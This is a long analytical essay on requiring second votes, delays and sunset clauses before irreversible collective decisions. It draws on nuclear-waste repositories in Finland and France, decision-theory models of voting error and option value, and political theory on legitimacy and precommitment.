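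The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document, and the treaty continued unchanged. If members had chosen a series of fixed terms in 1995, as some of them proposed, they could have used each renewal to demand progress on disarmament, but the same disputes could have put the treaty at risk. Their decision to extend it indefinitely removed all future renewal votes, and no second vote had to confirm it. A majority can vote to drop a sunset clause, and that vote may be harder to reverse than an ordinary renewal.

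The United Nations Charter has only a weak form of scheduled review. In 1945 many smaller countries disliked the veto that the Charter gave the five permanent members of the Security Council, so Article 109 allowed for a conference to review the Charter. If no conference had met before the tenth annual session of the General Assembly, a proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council could then call the conference, and no permanent member could veto the decision.

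The UN Charter set a date for discussing a review conference, and the General Assembly met that deadline in 1955 by deciding to hold one "at an appropriate time" and setting up a committee to choose the date. The committee never chose one, so the conference has never met, and the Assembly never reviewed the veto. Even if the conference had met, any of the five permanent members could have blocked an amendment by refusing to ratify it. Canada's fifteen-year deadline, by contrast, did lead to a meeting.

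### Expiry dates and the point of no return

A sunset clause ends a permission but does not undo what people did under it. It therefore protects against irreversible harm only if the permission expires before the decision becomes irreversible.

Suppose a council lets an owner fell trees in a 1,000-hectare ancient forest under a permit that expires after five years. If the owner may fell 50 hectares a year, at least 750 hectares remain when the council votes on renewal. Without an annual limit, the owner can clear the whole forest in the first year, and the expiry date gives a reason to hurry. Gersen points out that people may try to take all the benefits of a temporary law before it ends. A permission to do something irreversible therefore needs a cap on the amount as well as an end date.

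The decision can also become effectively irreversible before all the trees are cut. By the fifth year the owner may have built a road and a sawmill, and a hundred families may depend on the wages. The council could still save most of the forest, but refusing to renew the permit would be much harder than refusing the original one.

A trial is safer when it tests the option the group can reverse. In 1965 the British Parliament abolished hanging for murder for a trial period. The act would expire on 31 July 1970 unless both houses voted to keep it, which they did in December 1969. By then they had seen several years without executions, and they could still have brought hanging back. If Parliament had instead kept hanging for a five-year trial, it would also have learned something, but it could not have reversed any wrongful execution.

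### Finland's licences for Onkalo

The disposal of spent nuclear fuel is probably the closest real example of a staged decision that ends in an irreversible act. The fuel stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years, and several countries plan to seal it in tunnels hundreds of metres underground. Operators can retrieve it at first, but this gets harder as they fill the tunnels, and after the final sealing they would have to dig a new mine to reach it.

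Finland started preparing a solution for its spent nuclear fuel in 1983, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Finlandia acerca a Onkalo a su apertura*. Its law requires a decision in principle, then a construction licence, then an operating licence, as NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel* describes. The municipality of Eurajoki could have vetoed the project at the start but accepted it. Parliament ratified the decision in principle in 2001, by 159 votes to 3. The decision required Posiva, the company in charge, to confirm its surface surveys by investigating the rock at the depth where the fuel would lie. Posiva therefore dug an underground research facility, Onkalo, which later became part of the repository. It reached disposal depth in 2010, and the government granted the construction licence in 2015.

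Posiva applied for the operating licence at the end of 2021. *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* explains that the government may grant the licence only if STUK, the safety regulator, supports it. The ministry asked for STUK's opinion by the end of 2023 and extended the deadline three times. Part of the delay arose because, during the review, Posiva replaced the clay that helps to contain the radioactive material and had to show that the new clay would work. STUK did not promise to finish by a set date and said that it would assess safety only once it had Posiva's final documents.

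STUK gave a favourable opinion on 4 August 2026, according to Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026). The government granted the licence on 22 October, according to OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes*, and it runs until the end of 2070. Posiva cannot bury anything until STUK separately decides that the plant is ready to start. At the end of October nobody had announced a starting date, according to Blueconomy's *Scorie nucleari sotto terra per sempre* (2026). Antena 3's *Deșeuri nucleare îngropate la peste 400 m adâncime* reports that Posiva must also submit a safety assessment every ten years.

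The licence is a sunset clause on burial, but much of the fuel may be underground by the time it expires. Posiva plans to bury about 3,300 canisters by the 2120s, at a maximum of 60 a year. If it started in 2027 and always worked at that maximum, about 2,640 canisters, or 80 per cent, would be in place by the end of 2070. At a steady pace over the whole period, a little under half would be. A government that refused renewal in 2070 would stop further burials but would still have to decide what to do with the canisters already buried.

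### France's reversible repository

French law requires the country's planned nuclear waste repository, Cigéo, to be reversible. It would hold 83,000 cubic metres of highly radioactive waste about 500 metres below Bure, in eastern France. A 1991 law started the research, and in 2006 Parliament chose deep disposal with a reversibility period of at least 100 years, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo* (2026), a page on an anti-nuclear site. A 2016 law defined reversibility as later generations' ability either to continue building and filling the repository in stages or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. It also requires operation to begin with a pilot phase.

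Cigéo still has no authorisation. A public inquiry ran from 18 May to 16 July 2026 and drew 1,528 favourable and 1,548 unfavourable contributions, according to La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo*. A court refused opponents' request to postpone the inquiry and extend it to at least 90 days, partly because an inquiry is compulsory but does not itself authorise the repository, according to Boursorama's *Déchets radioactifs*. In September the inquiry commission supported the project with two reservations. It wanted Parliament to receive a review of reversibility every five years, and the pilot phase to be limited to 6,000 packages of waste and a restricted area underground.

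The limit on packages is like an annual limit on felling, because it keeps the amount of buried waste small until the next decision. The nuclear safety authority and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, must now give their opinions on a draft decree, which the government could issue in 2027 or 2028. Building would take about 20 years, and the first packages would arrive from 2050, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Déchets nucléaires*. Meanwhile, the waste agency is building a full-scale model of a storage cell in its underground laboratory, according to Andra's *Cigéo*.

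### Who can stop, and at what cost

| Stage | Who can stop Onkalo | Who can stop Cigéo | What turning back involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | The municipality, the government or parliament | The government, or a court that annuls the decree | Writing off the research; the waste stays in surface stores |
| Before the first burial | The government or STUK | The safety authority, which licenses the pilot phase | Writing off the shafts and tunnels as well |
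| During burial | STUK, or a government that refuses a new licence after 2070 | The safety authority, which can license full operation only after the government has brought Parliament a bill on reversibility | Lifting out the packages and building new stores for them |
| Final closure | STUK, which must confirm the disposal | Parliament, because only a law can authorise closure | Digging back into sealed rock |

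In both countries the right to refuse lasts until the end, but using it becomes increasingly expensive. France expects to spend €9.74 billion of a total €33.36 billion on initial construction before any package goes underground. Once packages are underground, turning back also requires somewhere to put the waste. The current plan does not fund retrieving packages, according to Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026).

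France has already seen a legal promise of reversibility fail. In 1999 the company StocaMine began storing toxic industrial waste in a mine in Alsace, under a permit that required it to be able to take the waste out again. A fire in 2002 ended deliveries after about 44,000 tonnes. The operator later removed some 2,000 tonnes, but the ground was slowly closing the tunnels, and once they became dangerous the right to retrieve the waste was of little use. In 2023 the state authorised leaving the rest there permanently, a decision that environmental groups fought in court.

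Finland's strongest check on long-term safety came before burial, when STUK demanded evidence about the new clay. A pilot phase can reveal leaks, fires and faulty lifts within a few years, but not whether clay and copper will contain the fuel for tens of thousands of years. Regulators have to judge that from experiments and models, however many stages the procedure has.

Keeping a repository open has risks too. Deep disposal is meant to let sealed rock keep people safe without anyone looking after it, but open tunnels need ventilation, drainage and guards. Surface stores also need constant care, although they preserve the option of burying the waste later. A longer reversible period gives later generations more time to change course, but it makes them responsible for maintaining the site.

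## How much a second vote or a wait reduces error

A group that has to approve a proposal twice will stop more bad proposals than a group that approves it once, but it will also stop more good ones. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this trade-off for organisations that choose investment projects. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), they argued that the way an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects how their individual mistakes add up. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they compared several arrangements, including hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it in turn, and polyarchies, where it goes ahead as soon as any one unit approves it.

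Double passage works like a hierarchy with two levels. A referendum that a government can repeat until it wins works like a polyarchy.

In a hierarchy, the chance that a project passes is the chance of a single approval raised to the power of the number of levels. Suppose each evaluator approves 20 per cent of bad projects and 80 per cent of good ones. With two levels, 4 per cent of bad projects and 64 per cent of good ones pass. With three levels, fewer than 1 per cent of bad projects and about 51 per cent of good ones pass.

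Sah and Stiglitz assume that evaluators make mistakes independently. That is a reasonable simplification for separate offices, but a poor one for two votes by much the same people on the same text.

### Two votes that may repeat each other

Let p be the chance that one vote approves a bad proposal, and q the chance that one vote rejects a good one. Let r be the correlation between the votes, from 0 (independent) to 1 (the second vote always repeats the first). In a simple model, the second vote repeats the first result with probability r and is otherwise decided afresh with the same chances of error.

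A bad proposal wins the first vote with probability p. It then wins the second with probability r + (1−r)p. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a wrong approval:

p² + r·p(1−p)

If 1,000 bad proposals each have a 0.2 chance of winning a single vote (p = 0.2), about 200 win the first. If the two votes are independent, about 40 of those also win the second, so the chance of wrongly approving a bad proposal is 0.04. If the correlation between the votes (r) is 0.8, about 168 win both and the chance is 0.168, slightly below the 0.2 for a single vote.

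A good proposal can now fail at either vote. It passes both with probability (1−q)² + r·q(1−q), so the chance of a wrong rejection is q + (1−r)·q(1−q). With q = 0.2, that is 36 per cent for independent votes and about 23 per cent when r is 0.8.

| Rule | Wrong approvals (share of bad proposals) | Wrong rejections (share of good proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | 20% | 20% |
| Two approvals, r = 0 | 4% | 36% |
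| Two approvals, r = 0.8 | 16.8% | 23.2% |
| Three approvals, r = 0 | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Two approvals out of three votes, r = 0 | 10.4% | 10.4% |

In the first three rows the two error rates add up to 40 per cent. When p and q are equal, requiring a second approval raises the rate of wrong rejections by as much as it lowers the rate of wrong approvals, so it helps only if wrong approvals do more harm or bad proposals are more common. Only the rule in the last row lowers both error rates. Sah and Stiglitz show that a simple majority of evaluators is best when the two errors are equally likely and an average proposal, approved without scrutiny, would break even. A group could apply this rule over time by holding a third vote whenever the first two disagreed.

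### When a second vote is worth the delay

Whether to accept that swap depends on what the errors cost. Let b be the chance that a proposal is bad, A the loss from a wrong approval, R the loss from a wrong rejection, and D the average cost of the delay. Compared with one vote, two required approvals lower the chance of a wrong approval by (1−r)·p(1−p) and raise the chance of a wrong rejection by (1−r)·q(1−q). Weighting each change by how often it applies and what it costs, the second vote is worth having if

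(1−r)·[b·p(1−p)·A − (1−b)·q(1−q)·R] > D

Suppose half of all proposals are bad, and each vote approves 20% of bad proposals and rejects 20% of good ones. A wrong approval does 100 units of harm and a wrong rejection does 10. If the votes are independent, requiring a second approval prevents an average of 8 units of harm per proposal by stopping bad ones and adds 0.8 by blocking good ones, for a net benefit of 7.2. If errors in the two votes have a correlation of 0.8, the net benefit falls to 1.44. A delay that does 3 units of harm is therefore worth accepting only if the correlation is below about 0.58.

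Only proposals that win the first vote are delayed. In this example that is half of them, so an average loss of 3 per proposal means a loss of 6 for each one that has to wait. Sah and Stiglitz count evaluations in the same way. In a two-level hierarchy, the second level examines a project only if the first approved it, so with these numbers each project gets 1.5 evaluations on average, while a two-member committee always needs two.

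Further votes add much less. If all the votes are independent, a third required approval gains 0.96 and a fourth loses 0.19, because few bad proposals remain to be stopped, while many good ones could still be blocked. In *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, Vermeule (2011) cites Confucius's remark that twice is enough, made about an official who thought three times before acting.

Whether a second vote helps also depends on the share of proposals that are bad. If approving a bad proposal loses 100, rejecting a good one loses 10, and the two error rates are equal, requiring two approvals does better than requiring one only if more than one proposal in eleven is bad. If only one in twenty is bad, the second vote does more harm than good even if it takes no time. This agrees with Sah and Stiglitz's result that a better pool of projects, or a higher cost of evaluating them, calls for fewer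 levels of approval.

Comparing two votes only with a single vote can overstate the value of the second. In the worked example, a group that votes once loses 11 per proposal on average. Two independent votes cut this to 3.8, but two votes with a correlation r of 0.8 cut it only to 9.56. Refusing every proposal would lose 5, which is better than holding two votes unless r is below about 0.17. Even voting once and tossing a coin after each yes to decide whether to go ahead would cut the loss to 8. When A is large, much of the gain from a second vote comes from refusing more often, which a coin toss also achieves. Sah and Stiglitz set aside the case in which an organisation should turn everything down. That is sensible for a firm that has to invest in something, but a group facing an irreversible proposal can often refuse it.

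The loss R is small if the proposal can come back. Rejecting a good tax reform that returns next session loses roughly a year of its benefits. If a council declines to protect a bird's breeding site and the bird has died out by the next session, the whole value of the measure is lost. In the example, the second vote gains nothing when A and R are both 100, and does harm when R is above A. Requiring a second approval therefore suits proposals to do something irreversible much better than proposals to prevent something irreversible.

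Bad proposals can also be reintroduced. If the votes are independent, three attempts raise a bad proposal's chance of winning twice in a row from 4 to about 11.5 per cent. Rules that limit new attempts, such as Estonia's one-year wait, preserve some of the gain from a second vote and also raise R.

The gain also depends on how accurate the first vote is, since p(1−p) is largest when p is one half. A second vote achieves little when voters almost always recognise a bad proposal or almost never do.

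### Where the correlation comes from

Nobody has measured r for constitutional amendments or treaties, since that would require knowing which proposals were bad. Nevada's voters and American legislatures mostly confirmed their first votes. This suggests that r is often high, but it could also happen if mistakes in the two votes were independent, because good proposals ought to pass twice.

The most obvious reason errors are correlated between votes is that the same people vote, with the same convictions and party obligations. Errors can also be correlated because voters lack the same information. If a defect is in an annex that nobody has studied, voters will miss it both times, and replacing all of them would help only if one of the new voters read the annex.

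Advisers matter too, because voters rely on them for technical questions. Vermeule points out that a patient gains little from consulting a dozen doctors if they all learned the same mistaken belief in medical school. He cites a review of laboratory experiments on estimating quantities, which found that three to six opinions provide most of the accuracy that could be gained by asking more people. A government that commissions its second assessment from the office that wrote the first will probably learn less from it than one that goes to a rival institute or another country's regulator.

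Adding less competent people can sometimes make a group more accurate if their errors offset those of the existing members. Vermeule reports an example in which three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, and no voting rule can guarantee a correct verdict. Adding two people who are right only 30 per cent of the time can guarantee one if their errors offset the judges' errors. He treats this as a theoretical possibility, and it would be hard to arrange on purpose, but it explains why a second body can be useful without being wiser than the first.

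Waiting between votes lowers the correlation between their errors, even when the voters stay the same. Vermeule cites experiments by the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, who asked people to estimate a quantity twice and averaged the two answers. The average was more accurate than a single guess, and the improvement was larger when the second guess came much later, probably because people had partly forgotten the first. Averaging guesses from two different people was more accurate still. Vermeule grants that voting on a hard question is not like guessing a number, but he thinks a similar effect is plausible.

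A longer interval also means a greater loss from delay, so the best length is somewhere between a few days and a generation. Suppose, in the example, that each year of delay loses 1.5 and that the correlation r is 0.8 after a few weeks, 0.5 after one year and 0.35 after three years. The net gain from the second vote is then a little over 1.3 after a few weeks, 2.1 after one year and about 0.2 after three years. These correlations are invented, but the pattern should hold wherever the first year brings more new facts and new voters than the third.

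An election between the votes changes some of the voters, which should lower r. But a low correlation helps only if the second body still judges proposals with reasonable care. A new majority that rejects everything its predecessors passed decides very differently from them, but its q is close to 1.

### Waiting for the facts

Requiring a second approval reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better information can reduce both. If a year's inquiry before a single vote cut p and q from 0.2 to 0.1, the average loss in the example would fall from 11 to 5.5. That loss is higher than with two independent votes but much lower than with two votes that have a correlation of 0.8. A group whose second vote would mostly repeat its first should therefore focus on gathering information before it decides.

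In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed the value of waiting for more information before taking a step that cannot be undone. Their main result is that a decision-maker who replaces the uncertain outcomes with their averages will take the irreversible step too often, because the averages leave out the value of being able to act on what one learns.

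Suppose a council can let a company fell an ancient forest this year or next. In a year, a survey will report whether the forest protects the town below it from floods. There is a 60 per cent chance that it does not, in which case felling now is worth 100 to the town, and a 40 per cent chance that it does, in which case felling costs the town 120. If the forest gives no protection, felling it a year later is worth only 90, because the town loses a year of income.

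Felling now has an expected value of 60 minus 48, or 12, so a council that had to decide once and for all should approve it. If the council waits, it fells only when the survey clears the forest, which is worth 0.6 × 90, or 54. Waiting gives up 6 in expected income but avoids an expected loss of 48, so it is better by 42.

That gain depends entirely on the survey and on the council's freedom to act on it. If either were missing, waiting would only bring a loss of 6. If the survey is right only three times out of four, waiting is still worth 28.5, more than twice as much as felling at once.

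Even a small chance of disaster can justify waiting. In this example, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance that the forest protects the town is above one in thirteen, or roughly 8 per cent. Below that, the lost income outweighs the protection. A rule of always waiting before an irreversible act would therefore be wrong here, and it would do worse where the information takes longer to arrive.

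The calculation also holds only if nothing else is lost during the wait. If the council needs the felled timber to replace a wooden flood barrier that might fail this winter, waiting could cause irreversible harm, and the council has to compare that risk with the risk of deciding too soon.

### Waiting when people want different things

The council in the forest example acts like one person with one set of interests. The option to wait can never harm a single decision-maker, who doesn't have to use it. It can harm a group, as *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) shows with a two-period model of an irreversible project.

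In each period some voters gain from the project and the others lose, and nobody knows at the first vote which side they will be on in the second. If the group approves the project at the first vote, the project stays in place for both periods. If not, the members learn their new positions and vote again. The question is which voting threshold the members would choose before they know what the project is or who will gain from it.

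If the first vote is final, a simple majority is best on average, assuming projects range evenly from very good to very bad. If the group can wait, and each voter has an even chance of gaining, the best threshold rises to between about 63.6 per cent and two-thirds, whatever the number of voters.

There are two reasons for the higher threshold. First, voters who know that approval will be difficult later are more willing to accept a good project now, even if they lose from it at first, and less afraid that a majority will force a bad one on them later. Second, the best projects tend to pass at the first vote, so those that reach the second are worse than average and deserve a stricter test.

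Messner and Polborn also find that being able to wait often leaves a group worse off, even if it uses the best threshold. Suppose a project costs every member of a large electorate 24 a year and brings 100 a year to those who benefit. Each person has an even chance of benefiting in each of two years. If the vote is final, somebody who would lose 24 this year can expect to gain 26 next year, so everyone votes yes. The average gain over the two years is 52.

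If the group can vote again next year, this year's losers do better by voting no. They avoid a certain loss of 24 and keep about an even chance that the project will pass next year, and that chance is worth 13 to them. Under simple majority rule, the project then passes at once only in the half of cases where most people benefit immediately, and the average gain falls to about 32.5. The possibility of a second vote lets each member hold out for better timing at the expense of the others.

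The result depends on members having conflicting interests and not yet knowing what these will be. Messner and Polborn say that their model fits poorly where people already know which side they will be on, as with quotas for certain jobs. It fits a country deciding whether to join the euro much better. In the forest example, where everyone wanted the same thing and lacked only the facts, the option to wait did no harm. Most real decisions involve both conflicting interests and missing facts, and the case for a wait is stronger when more of the disagreement comes from missing facts.

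Moldovanu and Rosar (2019), in *Brexit*, study a group that can vote repeatedly on leaving an arrangement it can never rejoin. Staying has extra value because the group can still leave later, so for the group as a whole, leaving is justified only by more than a bare majority. The required share depends on how much the group cares about the future. If the share of people who would gain from leaving is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent each time, their formula gives a threshold of about 69 per cent when next period's benefits count for 0.8 of this period's, and about 76 per cent when they count for 0.9. If most people will usually lose from leaving and the future matters enough, the group should never leave, whatever today's majority wants.

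Voters may leave anyway, because each one's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Someone who thinks the group will soon leave whatever happens has little reason to give up the benefits of leaving now. If enough people think this way, the group votes to leave, as they expected. The same voters, with the same interests, would stay if they expected each other to stay.

Requiring two majorities in consecutive periods removes this trap. After a vote to stay, supporters of leaving must win two votes in a row, so they cannot leave at the next vote. This guaranteed delay makes staying worth more to hesitant voters. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, quoted by Moldovanu and Rosar, suggested a similar rule after the 2016 British referendum, in which 51.9 per cent voted to leave the European Union. He would have required two popular votes at least two years apart, followed by a 60 per cent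 vote in the House of Commons.

Where leaving is sometimes the right choice, the two-vote rule makes the group wait even when a strong majority already has good reason to leave. Raising the threshold in both votes often makes this worse, and two simple majorities frequently do better than two supermajorities. Moldovanu and Rosar prefer a rule under which either side wins permanently if it wins by at least a fixed margin, and a narrower result leads to another vote. That rule makes a large no vote final, unlike the New Caledonian and Irish arrangements.

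In this model, a supermajority requirement makes up for the lost option to leave later, and requiring a proposal to win twice protects voters against their own expectations about each other. Neither rule corrects a shared factual mistake in the model, because its voters all know the size of today's majority and make no errors about the proposal.

### Careless first votes and deferential second ones

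So far p has been the same whether or not a second vote follows, but people behave differently when they know somebody will check their work. Vermeule lists three possible reactions. The first body may take more care, which he calls a sentinel effect, after studies in which a second doctor reviewed recommendations for surgery. It may become too conventional in order to avoid a reversal. Or it may become careless, trusting the second body to catch its mistakes.

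Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century justice of the US Supreme Court, expected a second legislative chamber to prevent bad bills just by existing. Opponents of second chambers expect one house to pass poor bills and leave the other to fix them. Vermeule thinks the setting determines which effect is stronger, and that both can occur at once. In a later chapter, *The Risks of Deliberation* (2013), he warns that second opinions can encourage the ill-considered decisions they are meant to prevent.

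Carelessness can cancel the benefit of a second vote, and a little is enough when errors in the two votes are strongly correlated. If the votes are independent, the chance p that a vote approves a bad proposal can rise from 20 to about 45 per cent in both votes before two approvals let through as many bad proposals as one careful vote. If the correlation r is 0.8, p need only rise to just under 24 per cent. A few members skipping the briefing could cause a rise that small. The risk is greatest in a first vote that everyone regards as provisional.

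The second body can also defer to the first. Vermeule describes this as an information cascade, in which forming an independent view takes a lot of time or effort, and people reasonably assume that those who voted earlier had good grounds. Later yes votes then look like extra evidence but add none. Brown and Garlick (2023), who studied more than 180,000 bills from 44 American states, argue that legislators without enough staff or time trust the other chamber to have vetted its own bills. The two chambers can then pass each other's bills with hardly any scrutiny from either.

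When the second body copies the first, r is close to 1 and the formula gives a gain near zero, but the harm from the delay remains. The total harm can be larger if the public takes two approvals as proof that somebody checked.

Vermeule gives two remedies for a cascade, which are to give the second decision-maker all the evidence behind the first opinion or to keep them unaware that a first opinion exists. Nobody can hide the result of a referendum or a parliamentary vote, so only the first remedy is possible in a public procedure. Publishing the evidence, including the objections that lost, is an easy way to lower r.

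In a 1992 article, the legal scholar Saul Levmore asked when two decisions are better than one. He compared a second chamber with a supermajority rule in a single chamber, and thought much of the second chamber's value came from limiting whoever sets the agenda. When members' preferences form a cycle, so that each option loses to some other, the person who chooses the order of votes can steer one house to almost any result, but steering two houses is harder. A second vote on an identical text, called by the same leaders, does little to limit them, since they have already chosen what the members may vote on.

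No number of votes makes a group infallible. Sah (1991) compares organisations to machines made from unreliable parts. Engineers can in theory build a completely reliable system from such parts, but only by using infinitely many of them. Adding parts also helps only if they do not all fail for the same reason.

Vermeule himself proposes that the US Supreme Court decide a point the same way twice, in different annual terms, before its ruling becomes a binding precedent. At present, a ruling binds lower courts as soon as five of the nine justices agree. The first judgment would still settle the case for the parties. He notes that Mexico's Supreme Court had to decide a point five times without contradiction. One of his examples is the US court's 1944 decision upholding the internment of Japanese Americans, in which a dissenting justice warned that the precedent would lie about "like a loaded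 weapon". A two-decision rule would not have freed anyone interned at the time, but the principle would not have bound later courts unless the justices had approved it again, perhaps after the war.

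## Whether deciding repeatedly makes a decision more legitimate

A second vote that catches mistakes does not by itself give the losing side a reason to accept the result. Defenders of staged procedures usually add an argument about what a group wants, which is separate from whether it judges correctly. This settled-will argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A binding choice should express the group's settled will and not a passing one.
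2. Agreement that lasts over time is better evidence of a settled will than agreement on a single day.
3. Staged procedures test whether agreement lasts.
4. Staged procedures therefore add legitimacy to the choices that pass them.

### Madison and Ackerman

James Madison defended the proposed United States Senate in *The Federalist 63*, in March 1788, partly because it could hold people back until they had thought again when passion or the false claims of self-interested men led them to demand measures they would soon regret. He still thought that "the cool and deliberate sense of the community" should prevail over the rulers, and in a free country would. He reproached Athens for condemning citizens to death one day and putting up statues to them the next.

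Madison wanted the second judgment to come from a different body, whose members would serve for six years and be chosen by the state legislatures. Athens had once asked the same voters again. In 427 BC its assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled, and to enslave the women and children. The assembly met again the next day and changed its mind, and according to the historian Thucydides, a ship carrying the new decision arrived just in time to stop the killing. Although the second vote was too close to show a settled will to spare the city, it showed that Athens had no settled will to destroy it, which was reason enough to stop.

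In *We the People* (first volume 1991), the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman argues that Americans make law in two ways. In normal politics, elected representatives decide while most citizens attend to other things. Very occasionally, a political movement wins the right to speak for the people as a whole. It must first show broad and deep support, then make a definite proposal and defend it through a long public argument, in which opponents have time to organise. Judges and officials treat its reform as part of the constitution only if the movement keeps winning.

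Ackerman finds this pattern in the founding of the republic, in the amendments after the Civil War and in the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of relief and economic regulation. The Supreme Court struck down important New Deal laws in 1935 and 1936. Roosevelt won re-election by a landslide in November 1936, and from 1937 the court upheld similar laws. The text of the Constitution stayed the same, but Ackerman holds that repeated election victories gave the court's new interpretation the same authority as an amendment. He also proposed a formal version of the test, requiring voters to approve a president's constitutional proposal at two successive presidential elections.

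These victories are doubtful evidence of what people wanted the Constitution to be. Roosevelt's voters were choosing a president during a depression, and many mainly wanted jobs. Ackerman can reply that the Republicans had campaigned on the charge that the New Deal violated the Constitution, so voters had at least heard the question. The agreement that Ackerman counts for the Civil War amendments is doubtful for a different reason. Congress made ratifying the Fourteenth Amendment a condition for seating representatives from most of the defeated southern states, and some of those states ratified it under military rule.

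### When a passing will is enough

Majorities often act on passing wishes, and few people object as long as the next majority can undo the result. A critic can fairly ask why a majority should have to prove that it means what it votes for, especially since the people who call its wishes passing are usually those who lost the vote.

The best reply is that some decisions outlast the support for them. If support for a measure lasts two years and its effects last a century, most of the people who live with those effects may never have wanted them. A tax that the majority can repeal as soon as it loses support doesn't create this problem. The case for requiring lasting support is therefore stronger when a decision takes longer and costs more to undo. It has little force in cases like the Virginia referendum, where judges annulled a majority vote because of a procedural fault, since the state would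 have redrawn the map at issue after the next census anyway. The judges could justify their ruling by the written rules, but hardly by the danger of a permanent mistake.

### What lasting agreement shows

Vermeule points out that arguments for second opinions assume a question with a right answer, on which people pool their judgments. The settled-will argument doesn't need that assumption, so it can also apply to a secession or a change of national symbols, where people disagree about what they value. But without that assumption, a change of mind between two votes can't be counted as the correction of a mistake, only as a change in what voters want.

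A settled will can also be unjust, and repeating a vote does not make up for excluding people from it. White voters across the American South supported racial segregation for decades. Repeated votes would have confirmed that support without making segregation any more legitimate for the black citizens whom the states kept from voting.

Madison thought that sudden passions spread less easily in a large country than in a small one, but that people in a large country might also remain deceived "for a longer time". If so, two votes in agreement may show only that the deception lasted from the first to the second. A delay makes agreement better evidence only if opponents can use it to reach the public, and that depends on money and a free press as well as time.

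It is also not obvious how long people must want something before their will counts as settled. Albert reports that 24 of the 27 amendments to the United States Constitution took, on average, less than two years and three months to go from proposal to ratification. Nevada's two votes to ban same-sex marriage were about that far apart, and voters still dropped the ban later. A test over a few years can rule out a panic, but it cannot show that people will keep wanting something for as long as an irreversible decision lasts.

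### Binding oneself and binding others

Every staged procedure is a rule that some people made earlier and that stops a later majority from acting at once, so its defenders have to explain why that majority should respect it.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses to explain why a person who foresees a moment of weakness can reasonably limit what he will be able to do when it comes. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any order to release him. Elster suggested that a society does something similar when it adopts a constitution.

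In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster withdrew much of the comparison. A society is not one person, and those who write a constitution may want to restrain their rivals or successors more than themselves. He quoted the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. That goes too far, since a party in power may accept limits because it expects to lose power, but it fits many procedural rules at least in part. Nevada's voters, for example, needed only one vote to adopt the rule that later petitioners must win two.

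The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a deeper objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He imagines a woman, Bridget, who is torn between religious beliefs. She decides firmly for one of them, locks up her theological books and gives a friend the keys, asking him never to return them. When her doubts come back months later, she asks for the keys. If the friend refuses, he sides with the earlier Bridget against the later one, though both have thought about the question. The sailors who kept Ulysses tied to the mast, by contrast, were saving him from weakness of will. Waldron compares Bridget's case to a constitution that stops citizens from acting on a changed view of their rights. The later citizens are in their right minds, and they disagree with the earlier ones and with each other.

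Waldron's objection is aimed mainly at judges' power to strike down laws, and it is much weaker against a delay. Suppose the friend tells Bridget she can have the keys in a month if she still wants them. He takes no side on religion, and she gets the keys unless she changes her mind. Requiring two simple-majority votes similarly lets a later majority get its way if it lasts, whereas a two-thirds threshold can block that majority for as long as more than a third of the members object. But a delay does take sides when waiting settles the question, as when a bird species dies out before a council holds its second vote.

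Anyone who objects to binding later majorities also has reason to worry about irreversible acts. *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (Andrae 2017) distinguishes the power to repeal a rule from the power to undo its consequences. North Carolina's 1776 constitution declared that its bill of rights ought never to be violated, yet the state has since replaced that constitution twice. No later majority can replace an ancient forest, however. Requiring a second vote before felling it restrains one majority for a few years, while felling it restrains every later majority.

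### Who gains from the existing rules

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues in *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007) that the ability to change the law is central to democracy, and that the Athenians were right to value it. Rules that are hard to change favour the status quo and the people who benefit from it. The original United States Constitution, for example, protected the slave trade from abolition until 1808 and barred any amendment to that protection before then. The rule served slave owners and traders, and the enslaved had no part in making it. Schwartzberg also argues that a ban on amendment often shifts change to the courts, where judges reinterpret a text that legislators cannot alter.

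In *Counting the Many* (2014), Schwartzberg extends the criticism to supermajorities. Under a two-thirds rule, one vote against a proposal weighs as much as two in favour. Requiring two simple majorities avoids this inequality on each voting day, and for constitutional change Schwartzberg prefers simple majorities combined with delay and further deliberation. But a double vote still favours the status quo, because supporters of a change must win twice and its opponents only once.

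A bias toward the status quo is defensible when an act is irreversible, since a town that keeps its forest can still fell it later. The defence fails if the status quo is itself doing permanent harm. A terminally ill person who wants an assisted death cannot use a law that parliament passes a year after he dies. In that case, delay mainly benefits people who can live comfortably with things as they are. The case for caution therefore depends partly on who bears the loss if nothing changes.

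### Losing for good

In a 1984 essay on majority rule, the German sociologist Claus Offe asked why people should obey majority decisions. Part of the answer is that the minority can hope to become the majority and reverse the decision. An irreversible decision removes that hope, and with it one reason to obey. One of his examples was nuclear power, and Andrae quotes his remark that the waste determines the living conditions of future generations for thousands of years, literally as a fact of nature.

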